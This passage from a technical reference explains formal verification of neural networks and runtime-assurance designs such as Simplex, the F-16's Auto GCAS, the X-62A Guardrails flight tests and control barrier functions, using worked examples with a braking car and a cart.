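| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same answer after small changes to an image | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same answer after small changes to an image | 123 of 200 |

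A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves most units in a fixed state. Transformers are also harder to bound because they contain more kinds of non-linear operation than ReLU networks. The contest's transformers have two or three layers and three attention heads, and their designers simplified them to make verification more feasible.

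Training neural networks for verifiability makes them easier to verify but lowers their accuracy. In one benchmark of image classifiers trained this way, one network classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that 66.0% stay correct when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. For changes four times as large, the figures for a network of the same design are 57.2% and 35.5%. Of 60,000 checks across six networks, 2,994 had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

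A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. Several tools gave wrong answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect results, while the winner had one, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from the usual search methods. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, against 123 for the winner. This result is hard to interpret because the benchmark's designers had removed most of the properties with findable counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly claimed a proof would probably not have been penalized. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

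Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months by having Claude Code write the program, came second in the contest. It gave no wrong answers, but its proofs, like those of the other verifiers, are only as reliable as the code that produces them. The organisers hope eventually to require every claimed proof to be in a form that other software can check, so that users would no longer have to trust the verifiers' own code.

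### Open loop and closed loop

Most of the properties above concern the network alone. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that one network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. This is an open-loop property, because the proof does not model how the aircraft move. In flight, each turn changes the aircraft's relative positions, which changes the network's next input. A series of advisories could each look reasonable and still end in a collision.

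A closed-loop property covers both the network and the equations of motion. Most closed-loop tools use reachability analysis, which computes every state the system could reach within a fixed time. They overestimate this set a little at each step, and the errors add up. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out that the resulting guarantees usually last for seconds, whereas a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is.

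Some researchers avoid simulating the motion by including a model of it in the network. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a neural controller keeps a drone stable. It combines the controller with a second, small network that approximates the drone's physics, so the verifier has only one network to check. Two tools solved all 80 problems. Their proofs hold for the approximation, and someone still has to show that it is close enough to the drone's real physics.

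### From a control envelope to a network query

In 2017, Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the safe regions for ACAS X to show that following a network's advice avoids collisions. Teuber and colleagues built such a combination, called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope already proved safe in differential dynamic logic and checks whether the network ever acts outside it.

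Suppose a neural network decides whether the car from the first section brakes or accelerates. The proof allows the car to accelerate only when v² + (A + B)(AT² + 2vT) ≤ 2Bd, and the invariant is v² ≤ 2Bd. VerSAILLE would use a network verifier to search for any speed v and distance d at which the invariant holds and the network accelerates, but the acceleration condition is false. With the earlier numbers, a network that chooses to accelerate when the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 41 m to go would be a counterexample, because accelerating at that speed requires at least 42.8 m.

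If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the network only takes actions that the envelope allows. The invariant then holds at every step for the same reason as before, so the car is safe for unlimited time. The verifier does not need to analyze motion because the proof of the envelope already covers it. ModelPlex would check the same condition while the car is driving, whereas VerSAILLE proves in advance that this check will never fail. VerSAILLE does not show that the real brakes match the model, so a monitor for the physics is still useful.

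Standard network verifiers cannot check this directly, because they accept only linear constraints and the envelope contains v². They also require queries in a rigid format that real envelopes don't fit neatly. The collision avoidance query had up to 112 conditions, and converting it to that format in the obvious way could have produced up to 39 trillion queries. Teuber and colleagues developed a second method, Mosaic, which needed about 19,000.

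Mosaic divides the input space into regions and encloses each curved boundary between conservative straight segments. An ordinary verifier then checks each region. Some of the counterexamples it returns will be false alarms caused by the straight segments. Near each counterexample, every unit keeps the same state, so the network is linear there. An exact solver can therefore test the original curved condition by reasoning about a handful of inputs instead of hundreds of units. This makes Mosaic's answers exact in principle, though its worst-case running time is still exponential.

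### Results for collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues tested the method on research networks that give climb and descent advisories, since the envelope from 2015 covers vertical manoeuvres. Each previous advisory has its own network of 270 ReLU units. The analysis covered every situation in which the intruder flies level, is within 8,000 feet vertically and is 6 to 40 seconds from a possible near-collision, while the pilot's own aircraft climbs or descends at up to 100 feet per second. It left out "clear of conflict" advisories.

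Two of the eight networks passed, those for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend", and each proof took about 20 minutes. The "do not climb" proof needed the exact solver because the straight-line approximation alone produced false alarms. The other six networks failed. For each of them, Mosaic took between two minutes and an hour and a half to find a first counterexample, and between 3.7 and 5.5 hours in total to map every unsafe region. Each network had between 5,259 and 49,428 such regions. In one case the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the network reversed it to a descent at the same rate, which led to an avoidable near-collision six seconds later.

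As with the ACAS X table, some of the counterexamples may be harmless, because a later advisory could correct the first. The two proofs rely on the assumptions of the 2015 theorem and use the version in which the pilot reacts immediately. When the team searched part of the space where intruders climb or descend, it found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed. A similar guarantee for ACAS Xu would first need a verified envelope for turns.

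The method also works outside aviation. For a network that controls a car following another, it took 47 to 300 seconds to prove the network safe or list its failures. A network the team trained to steer an airship in wind did very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

### The size gap to language models

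In 2024, the collision-avoidance networks, with 270 units, were close to the largest for which proofs could cover the whole input range. Similar work on safety over unlimited time had reached networks of about 30 units. Verifiers that check small neighbourhoods around single inputs had by then handled networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but these checks covered only a tiny fraction of the input space.

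Language models are much larger than any of these networks. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards, has 8 billion parameters, about 600,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network and 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers on which the contest winner solved 62% of problems. Memory becomes an obstacle before the number of cases does. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that standard implementations of bound propagation need all the weights and bound coefficients to fit on a single graphics processor. The paper adapts techniques for training large models to spread the load over several processors. This should allow bigger networks, but the bounds would still get looser with every layer.

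Most of the contest's image benchmarks test local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every input within a small distance δ of a given one. Local robustness suits images because it can be stated precisely without defining the right answer. It also takes much less computation to verify, because small changes to the input leave most units in a fixed state. In one of the tests by Katz and colleagues, a proof for δ = 0.01 took 6 seconds and a proof for δ = 0.1 around the same point took four hours.

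A proof that a network's answer is stable does not make the answer correct, and the vision transformers in the contest misclassify about four in ten test images. Proving that a language model is honest or harmless would be harder still, because it would require defining those properties in terms of the network's numerical inputs and outputs.

Current work on language therefore verifies smaller networks. A VNN-COMP benchmark called safeNLP tests classifiers that recognize sentences such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence and its rewordings into points with 30 coordinates, and the verifier checks whether a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box that contains those points. The best tools solved all 1,080 problems and found the property false in 662 of them. Some of these failures may not correspond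 to any real sentence, because a box also contains points that no sentence maps to. The proofs do not cover the language model that produces the points.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies a similar idea to guardrail classifiers, which flag harmful requests to a language model. Attempts to prove that classifiers based on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B flag every point in a box of harmful inputs produced counterexamples, even when several smaller boxes replaced the single large one. Weaker, probabilistic certificates succeeded, and at the best-performing threshold they covered 90% of the harmful inputs for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. These percentages refer to a statistical model of harmful inputs, not to real requests.

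*BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the probability that a language model's response to one prompt passes a given test. It searches the model's possible responses rather than bounding the network's internal values. It starts from the partial responses that tighten the limits fastest, and the limits draw closer as the search continues. This works on real language models because the method only has to run them. Each guarantee covers one prompt, and a program must be able to apply the test to each response.

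## The Simplex architecture and the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance

Proofs that cover a neural network's whole input range get very hard beyond a few hundred units. The Simplex architecture needs no such proof, because it treats the capable controller as untrusted and relies on the parts around it to guarantee safety. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the idea in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

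Sorting a list is a simple illustration. Suppose one sorting program is fast but unverified, while another, bubble sort, is slow but simple enough to prove correct. Bubble sort passes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and stops when a pass finds nothing to swap. The system runs the fast program first and then runs bubble sort on the result. If the list is already in order, bubble sort makes one pass and changes nothing; otherwise it finishes the sorting. The system also needs a verified swapping routine to keep the fast program from losing items and a timer to keep it from running forever. With these safeguards, a faulty fast program can waste time but can't cause a wrong answer.

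A collision cannot be undone, so a moving machine's actions must be checked before it takes them. In a Simplex system, an advanced controller normally drives or flies the machine. The baseline controller is a simple backup that engineers have proved safe from a known set of states, called the recoverable region. A decision module chooses which controller to use at each moment.

Only the baseline controller and the decision module need verification, for much the same reason that the braking car was safe with any driver. Suppose the machine is in the recoverable region. If the advanced controller's next action would keep it there, the decision module allows the action. If not, the baseline controller acts instead, and it has been proven to keep the machine in the region. Either way, the machine is still in the region at the next step.

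Engineers can therefore replace the advanced controller without redoing the proof. Sha began this work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which published *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first wanted the design to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running.

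### The switching rule

The recoverable region is easiest to find for a linear system, in which the rate of change of the state is a weighted sum of the state variables and the control action. Take a cart on a track that must stay within 1 metre of the centre and below 1 m/s. Its position is p and its velocity is v. The baseline controller accelerates it at −p − v, which pushes it back towards the centre and damps its motion. Hobbs and colleagues analyse this system with the quantity

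xᵀPx = 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v²

where x is the list of state variables (here p and v) and P is a table of weights. Under the baseline controller, this score falls at the rate 0.2p² + 2v², so it can never rise. A cart that starts with a score of at most 1 therefore keeps a score of at most 1. The states with xᵀPx ≤ 1 form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid when there are more variables. This ellipse reaches out to 0.92 m and 0.96 m/s, so it lies entirely inside the safety limits and can serve as the recoverable region.

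Checking only the position and speed limits is not enough. A cart 0.9 m from the centre and moving outwards at 0.9 m/s is within both limits, but its score is 2.0 and the baseline controller cannot stop it in time. Within the ellipse, the baseline controller may need up to 1.27 m/s² of acceleration, so if the motor can supply only 1 m/s², the region shrinks to scores of at most 0.62.

The decision module switches to the baseline controller if the next step could take the cart out of the region. Suppose the module runs ten times a second, the motor is strong enough, and the cart is at 0.6 m moving outwards at 0.6 m/s, for a score of 0.90. The advanced controller commands another 1 m/s² outwards. A tenth of a second later the cart would be at 0.665 m and 0.7 m/s, with a score of 1.16, which is outside the region. The decision module rejects the command, the baseline controller brakes instead,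 and the score drops to 0.83. A module that checked only the current score would have allowed the command, and the cart would have left the region.

For larger linear systems, a standard optimisation finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the limits. *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad, 2025) computes the ellipsoid and the baseline controller together, and allows for limited disturbances and limited control power.

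Nesti and colleagues used an ellipsoid to protect a pendulum that a small neural network balances upright by swinging a motorised arm. When the score reaches 1, a conventional controller takes over, and the network regains control only once the score drops below 0.1. Without that gap, control could switch back and forth many times a second. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and checks only the current state. The researchers acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next state, but they left the prediction out because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid was a cautious estimate. The omission caused no trouble in their experiments. They also sampled states on the ellipsoid's edge in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found none from which the backup failed. This is good evidence but not a proof, because the pendulum is not a linear system and they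 sampled only a finite number of states.

### What a slow monitor costs

In the braking-car example, the decision module has to take over earlier if it runs less often. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s². A decision module that checks every 0.1 seconds lets it accelerate when the obstacle is at least 42.8 m away. If the module checks once a second, the car can cover 21 m and reach 22 m/s before the next check. It then needs 48.4 m to stop, so the required distance rises by 26.6 m to 69.4 m.

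Suppose engineers set the braking threshold at 42.8 m and a busy processor delays the next check by a full second. A car that starts accelerating 43 m from the obstacle has 22 m left when the brakes come on, and it hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s. The proof should therefore cover the monitor's timing as well as the brakes and the engine.

### Auto GCAS

The best-known relative of Simplex in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. It is designed to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, often after passing out in a hard turn or losing track of which way is up. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The pilot acts as the advanced controller, and the system uses no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and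 Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out.

Auto GCAS checks the aircraft's current state in flight, because the aircraft has too many state variables and the ground varies too much to define an ellipsoid of safe states in advance. It repeatedly simulates the recovery it would fly if it took over now, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. It compares that path with a stored terrain map, using GPS to locate the aircraft. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the recovery begins when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of method implicit. Each check needs only one short simulation, and new terrain requires only new map data. But the check is only as accurate as the simulation, and errors build up as the simulated path gets longer.

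By a rough calculation, an F-16 diving at 45 degrees at 400 knots loses about 146 m of height every second. In a 5g pull, roughly 1g offsets gravity and the other 4g bends the flight path into an arc with a radius of about 1,080 m, so the aircraft loses some 320 m before it is level. If it first takes a second to roll, the recovery has to begin about 460 m (1,500 feet) above the ground, plus a buffer. A 3g pull would have to begin at about 780 m.

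In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn of nearly 9g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, was shouting a third order to recover when Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Keeping the system from interfering

The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, an automatic recovery when no collision is coming, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

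"Do no harm" means that Auto GCAS must not act in some situations, such as during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a component it relies on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. The pilot must also be able to interrupt a recovery. Under "do not interfere", the system stays inactive during landings, and the pilot can turn it off. For flying close to the ground, pilots can also switch from the normal mode to one with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

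The designers also had to quantify how early was too early for the system to take over. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, started a recovery when they felt they had to, and then rated its timing and their own anxiety. These flights led to a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just clear the ground. A takeover within that limit counts as nuisance-free because an alert pilot would already have acted. In the 45-degree dive above, 1.5 seconds is about 220 m of height.

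This criterion also explains why the recovery is so violent. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) describes a consensus that such a recovery must be "timely and aggressive", since a gentle one has to start earlier, when the pilot may still have the situation under control. Using a single manoeuvre also helps, because engineers can verify it in advance and pilots recognise it from their training.

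Before the system entered service, a test team flew 141 hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even if every one of them worked, the formula from the start of this reference would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 530, at 95% confidence. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and states that it can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind. The saves show that the system works in real emergencies, but they don't give a failure rate. The 98% is a claim about capability, which is harder to check than a list of saves.

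The F-35 received the system in 2019. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes ongoing work to expand and upgrade the F-16 version.

### AI pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. According to Edwards Air Force Base, machine learning had long been off limits in flight because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. When the X-62A's AI first dogfought F-16s flown by human pilots, safety pilots sat aboard as the last backup and could disengage the AI at any time, but they never had to. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the AI had taught itself to dogfight by practising and that the results are classified.

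Several projects have worked on automating that role. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft in formation with another. Under the plan, runtime assurance prevents collisions, a human pilot watches, and the test stays within a smaller range of speeds and altitudes than the aircraft can handle. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which an automatic filter kept a detailed model of the X-62A clear of another aircraft by correcting the neural network flying it.

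The strongest flight evidence comes from a system called Guardrails. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot in the place of an AI. Like Auto GCAS, it simulates a backup manoeuvre ahead of time, in this case a level 180-degree turn. Let h be the smallest margin to any limit along that simulated path, counting a condition that the turn ends safely. Guardrails then mixes the two commands:

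command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h))

The constant β sets how sharply the backup's influence falls as h grows. Far from any limit, h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. As h falls to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes full control. The gradual change avoids the jolt of an abrupt switch and lets the pilot keep flying along the edge of the permitted region. The safety theorem rests on the same argument as Simplex, since only the backup acts at the boundary.

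Guardrails passed all 14 test points over five flights, although the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test the pilot pushed against a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another the pilot kept rolling towards a virtual fence, and Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to it.

The g-limits held less exactly, and the measured force overshot the 0.2g and 4g limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails had clamped only the command, assuming the aircraft would follow it without overshooting. Its theorem holds only for a model that treats the jet as a point, with no wind and a simplified response to the controls. A wider margin on the command would probably have removed the overshoot. The pilot also felt Guardrails intervene well above the altitude floor, and when the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft bobbed as control shifted between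 the pilot and Guardrails. The team could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more authority near the limit, but chose to leave that authority with the pilot.

Fourteen tests against a hostile human are more demanding than fourteen against a cooperative one. An AI could still fail in ways no test pilot would think of. For those failures, the evidence of safety is the theorem and whatever shows that the theorem's model is close enough to the aircraft. Work on AI in the X-62A has continued. In February 2026, AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* reported that test pilots had used AI aboard an experimental jet to evade a simulated missile.

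### A standard for runtime assurance

Aviation regulators normally want evidence about how each piece of software was written and tested, which can't be supplied in the usual form for a neural network. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers another route for unmanned aircraft. ASTM, an international standards body, first published it in 2017. The unverified part, called the "complex function", may be a neural network or an off-the-shelf component. It is surrounded by an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, all of which must meet the level of assurance required by the aircraft's safety assessment.

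The input manager, which the simple Simplex design lacks, cleans up data from untrusted sources and checks that separate measurements agree with known physics before the monitor relies on them. ASTM also distinguishes the threshold that triggers a recovery, which the aircraft may cross in normal operation, from the bounds it must never cross, because crossing them means the whole system has failed. For the braking car, the threshold is the acceleration condition and the bound is d ≥ 0.

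Developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with little new paperwork, which was the original attraction of Simplex. The ASTM standard is a framework and does not itself constitute approval. It does not cover the integration of hardware and software. When ASTM wrote it, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones that contain complex functions.

### What the pattern needs

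F3269 defines a system's coverage as the conditions in which a monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can handle it. The guarantee holds only under those conditions.

A safe fallback must exist in every state the system is allowed to reach. Cars and hovering drones can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep moving, so its fallback has to end in something like a circle it can fly safely until someone decides what to do next. A spacecraft may need a safe orbit. Fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence. If it has a separate backup for each danger, it might pull up first and cross the fence. A combined design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

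The system must also detect danger in time, which requires accurate sensors, a valid model and a monitor that runs on schedule. Many monitors for driverless cars rely on cameras, which weakens the guarantee considerably.

The baseline controller must be isolated from the advanced controller it guards against. If they share a processor, a crash in the advanced controller or a cyberattack on it could disable both. Nesti and colleagues put the two in separate virtual machines on one chip, under a small program that divides up the processors and memory. In the pendulum experiment, the neural network's virtual machine cannot reach the motor directly, so every command passes through the trusted one. The monitor also treats a late command as a fault. On their rover, the trusted virtual machine has no internet connection.

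Even when all this holds, designers have to trade missed dangers against needless takeovers, because wider buffers catch more real dangers but also trigger more false alarms. Since real danger is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber it. If a collision threatens on one flight in 10,000 and the monitor raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, about ten takeovers in eleven are unnecessary. The right balance depends on how much harm an interruption does. An elevator door can reopen for no reason many times a day because people can take the stairs, but a fighter pilot may stop trusting Auto GCAS after one mistake.

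A milder intervention can ease the trade-off. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that steers itself on the ground with a neural network, and whose safety logic can slow the aircraft as well as stop it. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the monitor time to reduce its uncertainty, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. For the braking car, slowing from 20 to 10 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 40 m to 10 m.

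Cofer also raises the harder question of whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the component they protect. They could for ground collisions, because a roll and a pull-up are much simpler than everything a fighter pilot does. The equivalent for a car in city traffic is much less clear, since a sudden stop can itself cause a crash.

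## Verified backups for learned controllers

Auto GCAS protects a human pilot with one recovery manoeuvre, which engineers had years to study. Developers of learned controllers want the same protection, but they often retrain their networks, and many of their machines have no obvious backup. Researchers have therefore kept the Simplex pattern but changed its parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, still builds on that pattern.

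### Handing control back

In the original design, once the advanced controller proposed an unsafe action, the baseline controller kept control until a person re-enabled the advanced one. A network that made one mistake early in a mission would go unused for the rest of it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a rule for returning control to the network and a way to retrain it while the baseline controller is in charge.

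As with the pendulum in the last section, the network regains control only well inside the recoverable region. One test used a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, brakes of 1.6 m/s² and a required clearance of 0.2 m from obstacles. At top speed it needs 0.2 m to stop. With the clearance and another 0.01 m for blind spots between its sensors, the backup has to take over before the nearest obstacle is within 0.41 m. The network regains control only once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which rules out another takeover for at least four time steps. This return rule has no effect on safety, because the decision module still checks every action the network proposes.

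While the backup drives, the network keeps proposing actions, and a simulator works out what each would have led to. Training penalises any action that would have left the recoverable region. In 10,000 runs through a field of 12 obstacles, the backup stepped in on 456, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it reached its target 865 times and proposed an unrecoverable action 100 times. After retraining, it reached its target 970 times and proposed an unrecoverable action 8 times, which is still too often for a network without a backup. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, because retraining concentrates on situations the rover encounters.

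Phan and colleagues' other main test was an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The only backup is to switch off the pump, because the controller cannot remove insulin already in the body. They deliberately under-trained the network, and it triggered the backup in 250 of the first 400 runs but in none of the remaining 9,600. The decision module predicts blood sugar with a model of the patient, but real patients differ from one another.

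### Checking a plan instead of proving a controller

Neural Simplex still needs a baseline controller with a safety proof. Engineers can compute one for linear systems such as the cart, but no direct method exists for nonlinear systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for this proof.

The decision module always stores a plan, a sequence of commands that it has checked will keep the machine safe indefinitely. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline controller extends it into a full plan that starts with that command. The decision module simulates this new plan. If the new plan is safe, it replaces the stored one and the machine carries out the proposed command. If not, or if the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the stored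 plan.

In the braking example, suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 43 m from the obstacle. The plan "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop" needs 42.8 m, so the decision module accepts it and the car accelerates. The car is then travelling at 20.2 m/s with 41 m to go. Accelerating for another 0.1 seconds before braking would need 43.6 m, so the module rejects that plan and follows the rest of the stored one, which is to brake. The car behaves as it did under the acceleration condition, but nobody had to derive that condition.

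Safety follows by induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, and only another safe plan can replace it, so the system stays safe even if both controllers are wrong. A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second theorem. Under this theorem, the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the baseline controller and decision module find and accept a safe plan whenever one exists.

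One test of Black-Box Simplex used simulated F-16s that start on a circle and fly towards the opposite side. The baseline controller was a set of ACAS Xu networks designed for encounters between two aircraft, so each F-16 applied them separately to every other aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep them at least 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced much wider detours, with a closest approach of 5,342 feet compared with 1,600 under Black-Box Simplex. With fifteen, two aircraft collided under the networks alone, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The aircraft flew in something like a roundabout, though nobody had programmed them to.

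The fifteen aircraft together have 240 state variables, far more than exact methods can cover in advance. The design instead checks plans by simulation in flight, which takes computing time. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. Crossing the 90,000-foot circle takes nearly two minutes, so simulating a full crossing for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about half a minute, but the design picks new commands every two seconds. If the checks finished late, the aircraft would keep following their old plans, which would not cause a collision. Simulating the aircraft in parallel would remove most of the delay.

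These F-16 tests also assumed that the model predicts the aircraft exactly. When the model is uncertain, the decision module has to compute every state the plan could lead to. This took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with simple linear motion, but it would be much harder for aircraft with nonlinear dynamics.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate offers a cheaper check at each step, but someone has to find it beforehand. It is a function h of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state and satisfies

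dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero h cannot fall at all. A system that starts with h above zero therefore never reaches an unsafe state. For the cart in the last section, h = 1 − xᵀPx is a barrier certificate under the baseline controller.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives the switching rule from h automatically. The decision module uses a Taylor series to predict h one control period ahead from its current value and first few rates of change. It then subtracts a bound on the prediction's error and switches to the backup if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the state is too close to the edge of the range for which the error bound holds. For the cart at 0.6 m and 0.6 m/s,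 the simplest Taylor prediction of h is 1.14, while the true value is 1.16, and the error bound has to cover that difference. The prediction is a polynomial, which takes far less time to evaluate than computing reachable states.

Damare and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network had to keep the solar panels' output voltage within 3% of its target, with a standard power-grid controller as the backup. The neural network settled the voltage in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 to 116 for the backup. To see whether the rule switched too early, they replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the backup took over after 127 control periods, 3 periods (about 9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have left the safe range.

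They also searched 100,000 starting states in each of three set-ups for small input changes that would make the network fail, and found between five and eight per set-up. All of these caused a violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the backup in place. However, the proof assumed exact equations and a battery that never switched between charging and discharging. The journal version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), covers equations with a known error bound and systems that change modes, but control still switches to the backup only a few control periods before a violation would occur. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) addresses how to build the backup for systems with several modes.

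### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

Simplex gives the backup full control even when a small correction would do. A safety filter makes only the correction. It uses a control barrier function, which is a function h like the one above, except that the condition need not hold under one particular controller. It is enough that in every state with h ≥ 0, some available action satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h). The filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

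choose u to minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

For the braking car, a suitable function is h = 2Bd − v², which is the stopping condition rewritten. If u is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −2v(B + u). With α(h) = γh, the condition becomes

u ≤ γh/2v − B

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with B = 5 m/s², and the driver asks for 2 m/s² of acceleration. With γ = 1 per second, the filter allows this at 68 m from the obstacle. At 60 m it holds the speed, at 50 m it brakes at 2.5 m/s², and at 40 m it brakes fully. With γ = 10 it does not intervene until 42.8 m, where the acceleration condition would also have intervened. The designer chooses γ to balance early, gentle corrections against late, abrupt ones.

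Choosing h is the hard part. The obvious choice, h = d, fails for the same reason that checking only d ≥ 0 did. Also, if a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the filter requires more braking near the boundary than the car can provide, and the optimisation problem has no solution.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, review these filters and describe finding h for a nonlinear system with limited controls as an open problem. They add that several constraints can conflict, and that the filter can switch rapidly on and off near the boundary, which wears out motors. When the control action enters the equations linearly, the optimisation is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Otherwise it is hard to guarantee a solution in time.

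### Shields for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, so the agent may need protection during training as well as afterwards. In 2018 Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed building that protection, called a shield, from a specification in temporal logic. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, so it can state rules like "never enter the junction until the light is green".

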